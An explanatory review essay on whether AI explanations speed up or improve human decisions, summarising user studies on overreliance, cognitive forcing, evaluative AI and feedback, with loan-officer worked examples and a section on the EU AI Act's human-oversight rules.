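The loan officer has to halve her checks to be as fast as before. If she checks only 10% of cases, her average time falls to 19 seconds, which saves the bank five minutes per hundred applications. But she also skips 30 checks that she used to make. That is harmless only if the model's advice was right in those 30 cases. If one of the checks would have stopped a bad loan, the bank loses money on that loan.

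A safer way to break even is for the explanation to speed up each check by showing her where to look. If a check takes 15 seconds instead of 30, she can keep checking 40% of cases and still average 22 seconds. Because her average time is the same either way, a study of speed also needs to report what happened when the advice was wrong.

### The same advice with and without an explanation

*The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023) found that people finished sooner with explanations and often decided more accurately. The study tested several forms of explanation in a game called Coloured Trails and in a simulated radiology task. However, explanations did not reduce the errors people made by relying too heavily on the system, and sometimes increased them. Accuracy and automation bias can rise together if most of the advice is right, as in the example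 of the hundred loan applications. Although people finished sooner with explanations, their ratings of task load did not change.

Explanations had the opposite effect on speed in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025). Eight professional sleep scorers marked arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, in recordings of about three hours each. AI suggestions appeared either from the start or only after the scorer had marked the recording by hand. Some suggestions came without explanations, while others came with confidence scores and a display of the signals that most influenced the model's output.

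| When the AI helped | Median time, unexplained | Median time, explained | Score, unexplained | Score, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 18 minutes | 36 minutes | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| After scoring by hand | 38 minutes | 66 minutes | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of marked arousals that were correct with the share of true arousals that the scorer found. True arousals are those in the hospital's own labels, which the researchers had also used to train the AI.

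Scorers took about twice as long with explanations, but the slowdown would probably be smaller in ordinary work. The study protocol required them to engage with the explanations, and Kraft and colleagues saw them speed up after the first few. Each of the four conditions also used a different patient's recording, which may account for some of the difference in time.

It is also unclear what the extra time achieved. Kraft and colleagues report that explanations improved performance by about 30% when the AI helped after scoring by hand. They calculated this by dividing the scorers' results by the AI's own score on the same recording, which was 0.75 without explanations and 0.66 with them. The scorers' results rose by only 13%, from 0.52 to 0.59. Dividing by the AI's score is meant to adjust for harder recordings, but a recording that is hard for the AI may not be equally hard for people. When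 Kraft and colleagues instead used a consensus of human scorers as the standard, reviewing the AI's suggestions didn't improve the average score. Scorers found more of the true arousals but also accepted more false ones.

One scorer said the work went much faster with explanations. That scorer was 1.5 times as fast with them when the AI helped from the start, but took about twice as long when it helped afterwards. Relying on staff's impressions of speed could easily mislead a hospital.

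LLM explanations can also slow people down without making them more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people took much longer to respond when the explanation was extremely persuasive, which accounted for most of the difference in response times between conditions. People relied on the AI more when it gave explanations, but much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions, and their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

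### Thirty-two physicians and 59 patients

Time saved through practice can be mistaken for an effect of explanations. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023), 32 physicians at a Vienna hospital estimated the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients from their records. After each estimate, the physicians saw a computed survival probability, with or without an explanation, and could revise their answer. They then decided whether to admit the patient to intensive care. They believed they were using two AI systems, but both gave the same predefined advice.

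The median time per patient fell from 198 seconds for the first patient to 152 for the last, a drop of 23%. Physicians saw a random mix of explained and unexplained advice throughout, so explanations can't account for the fall. If the hospital had introduced explanations halfway through, it might have credited them with the faster decisions. The physicians did not give the advice more weight as they sped up, which suggests they were not saving time by deferring to it. Laxar and colleagues do not compare the time physicians took with and without explanations, so their study does not show whether explanations added time.

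The explanations did not make physicians follow the advice more either. The median weight of advice was 0.31 with an explanation and 0.35 without one, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet months later, physicians who remembered the systems rated their trust in the one with explanations at a median of 7 out of 10, compared with 4 for the one without. The explanation was close to a placebo, since it mixed real and fictional factors and displayed randomly generated values, but it seems to have raised trust without changing reliance.

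Laxar and colleagues describe the time pressure as high but realistic. The limit was four hours, or about four minutes per patient, but the median physician needed only about three. A physician with less time might have treated the explanations differently.

### Which kind of explanation is quickest?

Some experiments compare explanations only with each other, so they can't show whether any of them leads to faster decisions than the recommendation alone. In Herm's experiment, medical students were quickest when the explanation marked the relevant part of an X-ray, but there was probably no group that saw the AI's recommendation without an explanation.

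Two recent experiments measured time more carefully, though with few participants. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) tested 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each sorted 16 simulated security alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false alarms, with four alerts for each kind of explanation. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 22 clinicians each diagnose 40 simulated lung cases with a conversational AI, choosing from three possible answers.

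| Study | Form of explanation | Average time | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajhans | Written rationale | 16.7 seconds | 71% |
| Rajhans | Confidence score | 18.4 seconds | 65% |
| Rajhans | Confidence score with optional rationale | 19.1 seconds | 82% |
| Rajhans | Counterfactual | 21.2 seconds | 78% |
| Chu and colleagues | Table | 88.2 seconds | 96.8% |
| Chu and colleagues | Highlighted text | 91.7 seconds | 96.4% |
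| Chu and colleagues | Decision tree | 93.0 seconds | 97.3% |
| Chu and colleagues | Flowchart | 105.7 seconds | 95.5% |

In the security study, the fastest type of explanation led to more mistakes than a slower one. At these rates, an analyst with 100 alerts would take about 28 minutes and make 29 mistakes with written rationales, compared with about 32 minutes and 18 mistakes with a confidence score and an optional rationale. Avoiding 11 mistakes is worth the extra four minutes if some of them are missed attacks. Rajhans also reports that novices sometimes accepted written rationales uncritically, which may partly explain the speed.

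These percentages are imprecise because each is based on only 96 decisions. Rajhans, who works for the security software company Palo Alto Networks, calls for larger studies in real security teams.

In the lung study, the quickest format depended on how reliable the AI was. The decision tree took 79 seconds with the more reliable AI, the shortest time of any format, but 107 seconds with the less reliable one. The table took 85 and 91 seconds. Clinicians may have spent the extra time checking doubtful advice, in which case a hospital should not want to eliminate that time. Nearly all the decisions were right, and the best and worst formats differed by about four decisions out of 220 each, so the experiment could hardly have detected a format that made clinicians careless.

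Radiologists also respond differently to different kinds of explanation. Kraft and colleagues describe a chest X-ray experiment by Prinster and colleagues, published in *Radiology* in 2024. Radiologists were more accurate and more receptive to the AI's advice when the explanation pointed to features of the image than when it relied on typical examples. They were largely unaware that the kind of explanation influenced them. Radiologists who accept advice more readily will probably finish sooner, whether the advice is right or wrong.

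### Did fast deciders understand the explanation or skip it?

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of trust in which many participants barely looked at the explanations. In the online experiment, 283 people predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and answered again. Some saw no explanation, while others saw how much each input had mattered, shown as highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or text.

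People spent 1.9 times as long on the second answer with highlighting as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with a text. All three formats contained the same kind of information, so much of the difference was probably reading time. The researchers tested the bar chart and the text in a later round with a different model, so the comparison is less exact.

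Even so, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 44.8% of cases. The researchers had hidden an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one of the explanations, and 87% of those who saw it did not comply. Some may have read the instruction and taken it for a mistake. It also appeared in the easiest case, after every participant had given the right answer and the AI had agreed, so they had little reason to read on. Participants generally spent about half as long on the second answer when the AI agreed with them.

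Fast answers were at least as accurate as slow ones. Final answers that took less than two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds. Participants probably answered quickly when the case was easy, and someone who accepted every suggestion unread would have been right 73% of the time, because that was the AI's accuracy. The accuracy of the fast answers therefore doesn't show that participants understood the explanations at a glance.

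When people and the AI disagreed, people switched to the AI's answer in 48% of cases when it was right and in 34% when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference. The texts took longest to read but did not clearly improve this ability. Among participants with no experience of AI, those who saw texts switched in 76.7% of cases when the AI was right and in 73.3% when it was wrong. They spent more time and followed the AI more often, but were hardly better at telling when it was right. For participants with AI experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%. Spillner and colleagues did not test these subgroup differences statistically.

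Slow decisions aren't necessarily careful. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake deliberated longer but tended to resist wrong advice less often.

One of Kraft's sleep scorers shows skipping most clearly. Given unexplained AI suggestions from the start, this person looked only at the passages the AI had marked, accepted almost all of them, and finished a recording in five minutes, compared with a median of 18. This scorer's arousal count was closer to the hospital's labels than anyone else's because the AI happened to do well on that recording. That session alone would make the scorer look exemplary. On two other recordings, however, the same person scored by hand first, then reviewed the AI's suggestions, and ended up with 19 more correct arousals but also 80 more wrong ones, judged by the scorers' consensus.

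### When the user is in a hurry

Time pressure changes how people use advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), online participants solved logic puzzles, using a set of rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Participants saw its advice either with the puzzle or after answering alone. For part of the session, an on-screen clock showed a suggested time of 60 seconds per puzzle.

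The table shows results from the first experiment, which had 159 participants. The score gives half credit for choosing a second-best medicine. Overreliance is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people ended up agreeing with.

| | Time, no clock | Time, with clock | Score, with clock | Overreliance, with clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 63 seconds | 41 seconds | 59% | – |
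| Advice first | 48 seconds | 39 seconds | 72% | 56% |
| Advice after own answer | 65 seconds | 56 seconds | 75% | 42% |

Under time pressure, people who saw AI advice first scored 13 points higher than people without AI. They were barely faster, because the time pressure had already made everyone hurry.

The timing of the advice makes a larger difference to speed. At these rates, a person given advice first could complete about 31 puzzles in 20 minutes, earning about 22 points and losing 9. A person given advice after their own answer could complete about 21, earning about 16 points and losing 5. Advice first is better if each unfinished puzzle stands for a patient who goes untreated. If the number of cases is fixed and the person can finish them in time either way, the extra speed is worth little, and advice first still leads to more errors.

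Participants in this experiment alternated between working with and without the clock, and those who had worked with it kept hurrying after it was removed. Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 316 people, each of whom had the clock either throughout or not at all. With the clock, people decided faster but overrelied more on the advice when it came first than when it came afterwards, and accuracy was similar. Without the clock, the two arrangements did not differ clearly in speed, overreliance or accuracy. A bank that tests its software on officers who aren't rushed could therefore miss overreliance that appears on busy days.

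Every recommendation came with an explanation, which named a symptom that led to the suggested medicine. The experiments therefore show how the timing of explained advice matters, but not whether the explanation itself saved time.

Swaroop and colleagues split participants into those who overrelied more on AI and those who overrelied less, and found that people mostly stayed in the same half from the first part of the session to the second. Among participants who saw a mixture of arrangements, only those who overrelied less did better than both the AI alone and people without AI. Swaroop and colleagues suggest slowing habitual overreliers down by showing them advice only after they have answered. Their decisions would take longer, but these are the people whose speed is most likely to come from accepting bad advice.

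The suggestion comes from an exploratory analysis, and nobody has yet tested whether assigning people to an arrangement according to their habit helps. Twenty minutes of consistent behaviour is also weak evidence that overreliance is a trait. In the first experiment, people's behaviour in an opening round without time pressure did not predict whether they would overrely later, although that comparison included only 41 people. A bank might therefore have to observe an officer working under time pressure to learn whether she overrelies in those conditions.

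Swaroop and colleagues also say that overreliers answered faster, but their evidence is hard to interpret. They report correlations of −0.04 and −0.02 as highly significant, which is impossible with fewer than 150 people in each comparison. They may have mislabeled regression slopes as correlations.

Showing the AI's advice first seems reasonable when a hurried user tends to question advice and the AI is usually right. If the user tends to accept advice and errors would have serious consequences, it is probably worth taking a few seconds for them to reach their own answer first. A designer could also leave out the recommendation and show only information about the case. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which concerns medical emergencies, cites evidence that people engage more deeply with an explanation when no recommendation comes with it. However, deeper engagement takes time,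 which a doctor may not have in an emergency.

### Time saved in real work

No field study appears to have measured how much time explanations save or add in everyday decisions. Savings from AI systems as a whole are better documented, for example in the MASAI trial, where the number of mammogram readings fell. Reviews cited by Kraft and colleagues found that only about 20% of evaluations of XAI methods involve user studies, and about 5% have real users doing real tasks. Kraft's own experiment comes close to testing real use, since professional scorers worked with real patient data, but they scored old recordings while a moderator watched.

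A bank could measure the effect fairly easily by hiding the explanation on a random half of applications, recording how long officers take to decide, and having a second officer re-examine a sample from each half for errors. The random choice would separate the effect of the explanation from that of the AI. Running the test for several months would show whether officers read explanations faster with practice or stop reading them.

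A measure of decision speed should also count the time spent after the decision. The experiments stop timing when the person answers, but a loan officer may later have to tell an applicant why the bank refused him, or justify the decision to an auditor. An explanation that takes six seconds to read adds ten minutes to every hundred applications. If it saves the officer one 15-minute search through an old file in that time, the bank saves time overall, provided that the explanation is faithful to what the model did.

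## Which designs make people check the AI's advice?

Checking a recommendation against the file takes a loan officer time and effort, and if the model is good, she will usually find nothing wrong. Skipping a check can therefore be a reasonable choice rather than a lapse of attention. If overreliance comes from such choices, a designer can reduce it by making checks take less effort or by making them harder to skip.

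### When is a check worth the effort?

Let p be the chance, in the officer's opinion, that the recommendation is right. L is the loss if she follows a wrong one, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, and c is the cost of checking, in the same units as L. A check is worth making when

(1 − p) · L · d > c

In a hypothetical case with p = 0.9, L = 10 and d = 0.5, the expected benefit of a check is 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5, so she skips a check that takes 0.6 in effort. An explanation that shows her where to look cuts the effort to 0.3, which makes checking worthwhile. But if the explanation also makes the model seem more competent and raises p to 0.95, the benefit falls to 0.25, which is less than the effort, and she skips the check again.

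The rule assumes that a check can only help, whereas in practice an officer may also talk herself out of good advice. Suppose her checks lead her to reject half of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones. If the model is right on 90 applications in 100, she catches 5 errors and makes 4.5 new ones. When both kinds of error are equally costly, checking improves on simply accepting the advice only if

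share of wrong advice rejected / share of right advice rejected > a / (1 − a)

where a is the model's true accuracy. The right-hand side is 3 for a model that is right 75% of the time and 9 for one that is right 90% of the time. A design that only makes people more doubtful will therefore cost accuracy when the model is good. To help, it has to make them reject wrong advice far more often than right advice.

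### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested a cost-benefit account of this kind on 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right in 80% of the mazes. Its explanation was a line drawn from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the line crossed a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

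The first study varied the size of the maze. The line made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones. In large mazes, it reduced overreliance. If the estimate is on a log-odds scale, as it appears to be, the odds of following wrong advice were about 5.7 times as high without the line. People can solve a small maze almost as quickly as they can check a line through it, but in a large maze, checking the line is much less work than solving the maze.

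The other studies changed the explanation or the reward:

- Written directions ("left, up, right") led to more overreliance than the line did, and to about as much as the suggestion alone.
- When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version.
- People overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.
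- In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to read and on explanations of harder mazes.

These results fit the rule's predictions about the effort of checking and the loss from an error. The evidence on reward and maze size is stronger than that on the form of the explanation, because the researchers later recruited the people who saw written directions or the blue line and compared them with participants from the earlier studies.

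Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately kept trust out of their experiments, for example by not telling people how accurate the AI was. The experiments therefore don't test whether an explanation can raise trust enough to cancel the benefit of an easier check. There is a hint that it need not, because overreliance didn't rise when people got written directions, as it should have if merely having an explanation made the AI seem more reliable.

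### Checking the answer rather than the reasoning

A line through a maze is an unusual explanation because it lets the person check the answer itself. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make better decisions only to the extent that they make this kind of checking possible. In one example, an AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born. If it answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer at a glance. In another example, the AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The highlights may show exactly what influenced the AI, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible, so the reader has to read the whole review to find the mistake.

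Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the answer. In the five cases where it did, people and AI together outperformed either alone. In the other 24, this happened only three times, and in those three it also happened without the explanation.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were known. The five successes also involved mazes and questions with definite answers, so the type of task may have mattered as much as the type of explanation. Fok and Weld partly accept this, since they think that in most decision tasks no explanation makes the AI's advice easy to check.

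Lending is one of those tasks. A loan officer can confirm from the file that an applicant missed two payments, but not that he will default next year, since two applicants with identical files may turn out differently. This keeps d low for the final decision, though a check can still catch a misread payslip or a debt that the model counted twice.

For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider it more important for an explanation to be verifiable than faithful. A source that proves the answer is useful even if the AI reached the answer some other way. This suggests a practical use for LLMs, which can point to a page as well as argue for a conclusion. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, cites an experiment in which overreliance was lower when LLM answers listed sources. The benefit depends on people opening the sources, because a list that nobody opens could raise p without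 helping anyone find errors.

### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes people think before they accept advice. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". A forcing step makes people put in some of the effort in advance. Once they have formed their own view, comparing it with the recommendation takes little extra effort.

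In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons for them. It correctly identified the ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it failed to recognise that ingredient, so an attentive person could notice that something on the plate was missing from its list of ingredients.

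Some participants saw the explained advice at once. Others had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. These three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them. It covers the choice of ingredient to remove and the 199 people in the analysis.

| | No AI | Explained advice | Explained advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
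| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced agreement with wrong advice by a quarter, and people found the right ingredient more than three times as often when the AI was wrong. They still did much worse on those meals than people without any AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, which means that forcing must have cost some right answers where the AI was right. The size of that loss follows roughly from the table:

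without forcing: (56 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75 = 72% right when the AI was right

with forcing: (57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75 = 67%

People therefore gained about 19 points where the AI was wrong and lost about 5 where it was right. The gain was nearly 4 times the loss, only a little above the 3 times needed to break even with an AI that is right 75% of the time. On these estimates, forcing improved people's ability to tell wrong advice from right, rather than only making them doubt all advice more. But it might have lowered accuracy with a better AI.

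Participants did not particularly like forcing. They rated the system's complexity at 2.95 out of 5 with forcing and 2.64 without. People who said they enjoyed demanding mental work disliked it most clearly. Their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56, and their wish to use the system often fell from 3.75 to 3.44, while other participants' ratings did not drop significantly.

Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing mainly benefits people who enjoy hard thinking, which could widen the gap between them and others. The evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of right ingredients by 21 percentage points in this group and by 17 among the rest. The difference was larger only when the researchers also required the best replacement, and few people in either group found it.

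### Is it enough to answer first?

The simplest way to force people to think for themselves is to ask for their answer before showing them the AI's advice, and many experiments already do this. In Swaroop and colleagues' study, which used puzzles about aliens, it reduced overreliance under time pressure, but people took longer. In Xu and colleagues' study of skin photographs, whether people answered before or after seeing the advice made little difference to their final accuracy.

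*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) shows that the protection can be weak. In the study, 108 people each answered 20 questions about meals for a person with diabetes. They answered each question alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with one of six additional aids. People who started with the right answer gave it up in 94 of the 203 cases where the AI was wrong (46%). Those who started with a wrong answer corrected it in 200 of the 481 cases where the AI was right (42%).

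So people gave way to bad advice about as often as they benefited from good advice. The study shows that writing down an answer first isn't enough to make people stick to it when it is right. Since everyone answered first, it can't show how they would have behaved if they had seen the advice at the start.

Two of the additional aids required more effort from participants. In one, the AI asked questions about its own suggestion, and in the other, participants entered their own feedback. Neither significantly improved accuracy. With 18 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. But these aids also take time, so a bank would need better evidence before making officers answer questions on every file.

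### Evidence for every option

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Tim Miller, 2023) proposes removing the AI's recommendation. In Miller's design, called evaluative AI, a loan officer chooses a possibility to examine, such as "this applicant will repay", and the software shows her the evidence for and against it. She can then examine the opposite possibility the same way. She can't simply accept a recommendation because there isn't one, but she could still pick whichever option has the longer list of evidence.

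One way to produce such lists is to ask how much more common a fact is if a possibility is true than if it is false. Suppose nine applicants in ten repay, which is odds of 9 to 1. Suppose also that a long-held job is twice as common among people who repay as among people who default, and that high debts are 0.4 times as common. For an applicant with both, the odds of repayment are

9 × 2 × 0.4 = 7.2 to 1, or about 88%

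The weight of evidence is the logarithm of each ratio. It is positive when a fact supports repayment and negative when it counts against it, so here it is +0.69 for the job and −0.92 for the debts. The calculation assumes that the two facts are independent within each group, which is doubtful if people with steady jobs find it easier to borrow.

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that used this method to help people judge whether house prices were low, medium or high. Some participants saw a recommendation and the evidence behind it, while others saw evidence about all three price levels and no recommendation. The second group made more accurate decisions and overrelied on the AI less, though they underrelied on it slightly more. These results are consistent with people getting better at recognising when the model was right or wrong, since accuracy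 would probably have fallen if they had only become more sceptical of a good model. A third group saw evidence only for the AI's choice, without being shown the choice itself, and underrelied more than the group that saw evidence about every option.

A preregistered experiment by an independent researcher did not find the same benefit. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 participants to estimate the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income. He scored each estimate by its squared difference from the truth (1 if the person earned more than the median, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

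| What people saw | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 seconds |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 seconds |
| Evidence for and against, always shown | 0.185 | 56 seconds |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 seconds |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 seconds |

The differences in score were not statistically significant, so the table doesn't show that evidence on request does harm. The difference in time between the people who could request evidence and those who saw only a recommendation was significant. Only 57 of the 91 people in the first group opened the evidence in every round. Le and colleagues' participants saw some evidence without asking for it, which may explain part of the disagreement between the studies, because even pressing a button adds a little effort to checking.

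Miller's own later work is more cautious about accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two situations apart from how much evidence they need before they say yes:

sensitivity = Z(hits) − Z(false alarms)

threshold = −½ [Z(hits) + Z(false alarms)]

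Z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Suppose one officer flags 69% of the bad loans and 31% of the good ones, while another flags 84% and 50%. Both have a sensitivity of about 1, so they are equally good at telling bad loans from good ones. The first has a threshold of 0 and the second has one of −0.5, so the second needs less evidence to call a loan bad.

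In the experiment, recommendations lowered people's thresholds by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations lowered them by 0.34. People who saw only evidence had thresholds close to those of people without AI. But neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the designs. People who saw only evidence also took longer, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation.

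Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias. The change may not have been for the worse, because people without AI were already very reluctant to say that a theme was present. A lower threshold would matter more in a criminal investigation, where a false match can lead to an arrest. Sensitivity in this study measures how well people judged the words, so it doesn't directly measure whether they could tell when the AI was wrong.

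Having an LLM write out the evidence doesn't solve the problem by itself. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested an LLM's written analysis on two tasks, predicting income and predicting whether offenders would reoffend. Two ways of presenting the analysis produced no significant differences in accuracy, overreliance or underreliance on either task. Evaluative AI may still be useful where people know enough to weigh the evidence, but the case for it depends heavily on the house-price experiment.

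### Telling people where the AI fails

A warning about a model's limitations changes p. If the officer comes to believe the model is less reliable than she thought, she has more reason to check its advice. But a general warning has this effect on every application, and could lead her to reject more good advice along with the bad.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested such a warning in a preregistered study of 418 people in the United Kingdom. Participants looked at 15 AI assessments of skin lesions, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heat map. Beforehand, one group saw no example assessments, a second saw examples in which the AI was confident, a third saw examples in which it was unconfident, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group saw both kinds of example and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening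 a photograph could greatly change the AI's output.

Participants rated how much they trusted each assessment and how accurate they thought it was. The researchers compared these ratings with six measures of the AI's performance. On three of the six, the match between trust and performance differed significantly between the group with the warning and the group without examples. The researchers call the differences inconsistent. Trust in the system as a whole, measured by a questionnaire, did not differ between groups once the researchers controlled for individual differences such as a general tendency to trust.

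The set of 15 cases people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how closely their trust matched the AI's performance, and the introduction added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues suggest that people noticed differences in the quality of the AI's predictions, but some of the variation must occur even if nobody notices them. If everyone's trust is 70%, people who see an AI with 70% accuracy are perfectly calibrated, and those who see one with 50% accuracy are off by 20 points.

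The warning also gave people little to act on. Someone who knows that brightness can cause errors still can't tell whether it has caused one in a particular photograph. A more useful warning would identify the kinds of cases the model often gets wrong, such as people who have just become self-employed. Rieger and colleagues (2025) found that explaining an AI's weaknesses improved joint performance in a dynamic control task, so disclosure can help in some settings. Ventura's study measured ratings rather than decisions, so it doesn't show whether its warning would have changed what people did.

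### Letting people learn how the cases turned out

Outcome feedback can change p separately for each kind of case. The loan officer in the earlier example believes the model is right 80% of the time for everyone, but the true figures are 95% for salaried applicants and 50% for the self-employed. With L = 10 and d = 0.5, she expects a benefit of 1.0 from any check, which exceeds c = 0.6, so she checks everyone. After she learns the outcomes of enough old cases, the expected benefit is 0.25 for salaried applicants and 2.5 for the self-employed. She can then check only the self-employed, which saves time and avoids some mistaken rejections of good advice.

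The studies that Berger and colleagues reanalysed did not vary feedback, but an experiment by Ahn and colleagues (2024) did, along with how interpretable the model was. Feedback raised trust more reliably than interpretability did, but neither improved performance much, so the experiment gives only weak support to the idea that feedback teaches people when to disagree with the AI.

How much people learn probably depends on whether the errors follow a visible pattern. In three studies with case-by-case data, Berger and colleagues found that people moved towards a better-performing AI over time only when they had informative signals. Ventura's participants never learned which assessments were right, and their calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. Feedback also takes time, because somebody has to assemble past cases with known outcomes and officers have to work through them.

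### Forcing a check only where it is likely to pay

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective forcing steps only on the small share of cases where they are most likely to improve the decision. The earlier illustration shows why this could work. When the officer checked all 100 recommendations, she caught 5 errors and made 4.5 new ones, a net gain of 0.5 correct decisions. Suppose that 8 of the model's 10 errors fall among the 20 applications where its confidence is lowest, and the bank asks her to answer first only on those. If she checks as accurately as before, she catches 4 errors and wrongly rejects 0.6 of the 12 right recommendations. Her net gain rises to 3.4 correct decisions, with a fifth of the checks.

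The gain would shrink if the applications that are hard for the model are also hard for her. If she spotted only 20% of the errors among them, she would catch 1.6 and her net gain would be 1.0. The model made the other two errors with high confidence, so they would go through without a forced check in either case. As with deferral, the bank could find such errors only by reviewing a random sample of the confident cases.

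## Does human oversight work in law and in practice?

A bank can choose whether officers must give their own answer before seeing the model's on its hardest applications. In the European Union, the AI Act, adopted in 2024, will soon also require the bank to put someone in a position to overrule the model. This requirement applies to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring and software that sorts job applications as examples.

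Keeping an officer involved doesn't take a credit model out of the high-risk category. According to Mondaq's legal commentary *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, not as a reason to classify them as less risky.

### What the AI Act requires

The act divides duties between the provider, usually the company that develops a system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. A bank that builds its own credit model is both.

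Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy, its limitations and any known circumstances that could make it less accurate. "When appropriate", the instructions must also cover its performance for particular groups of people. A provider that knew its model misjudged people who had just become self-employed would probably have to disclose this.

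Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. The provider must deliver it in such a way that they can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Under Article 86, an applicant whom the bank refuses on the basis of a high-risk system's output has the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the applicant believes it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

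None of these articles requires the software to explain every output to its user. Article 13 requires information on the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a bank might comply by showing the officer a well-documented score without reasons. Article 86 requires an explanation for the applicant, who may want to know what to change, but not one that would help the officer catch an error before the decision.

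The AI Act's duty to keep people aware of automation bias is unusual in law, and it may not achieve much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the act for unevenly dividing responsibility for this bias between providers and deployers. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but it doesn't control how many files an officer gets each day or whether her manager complains when she overrides the model.

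Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a watch list. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. If each person independently missed 20% of false matches, both would miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2). But if both see the same high confidence score, they may miss the same false matches, which would make the second check less useful.

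### When the rules apply

These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 13 and 14. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as lending and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

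It also exempts systems already in use before the new date until their design changes significantly. This exemption matters more to a bank than the delay, because a bank that introduces a credit model in November 2027 and doesn't change its design significantly could run it for years without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

It is less clear when Article 86, the right to an explanation, starts to apply. The postponement doesn't name the chapter that contains it, so read literally, the right has applied since August 2026. But the provisions that classify a system as high-risk don't take effect until December 2027, and a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until then.

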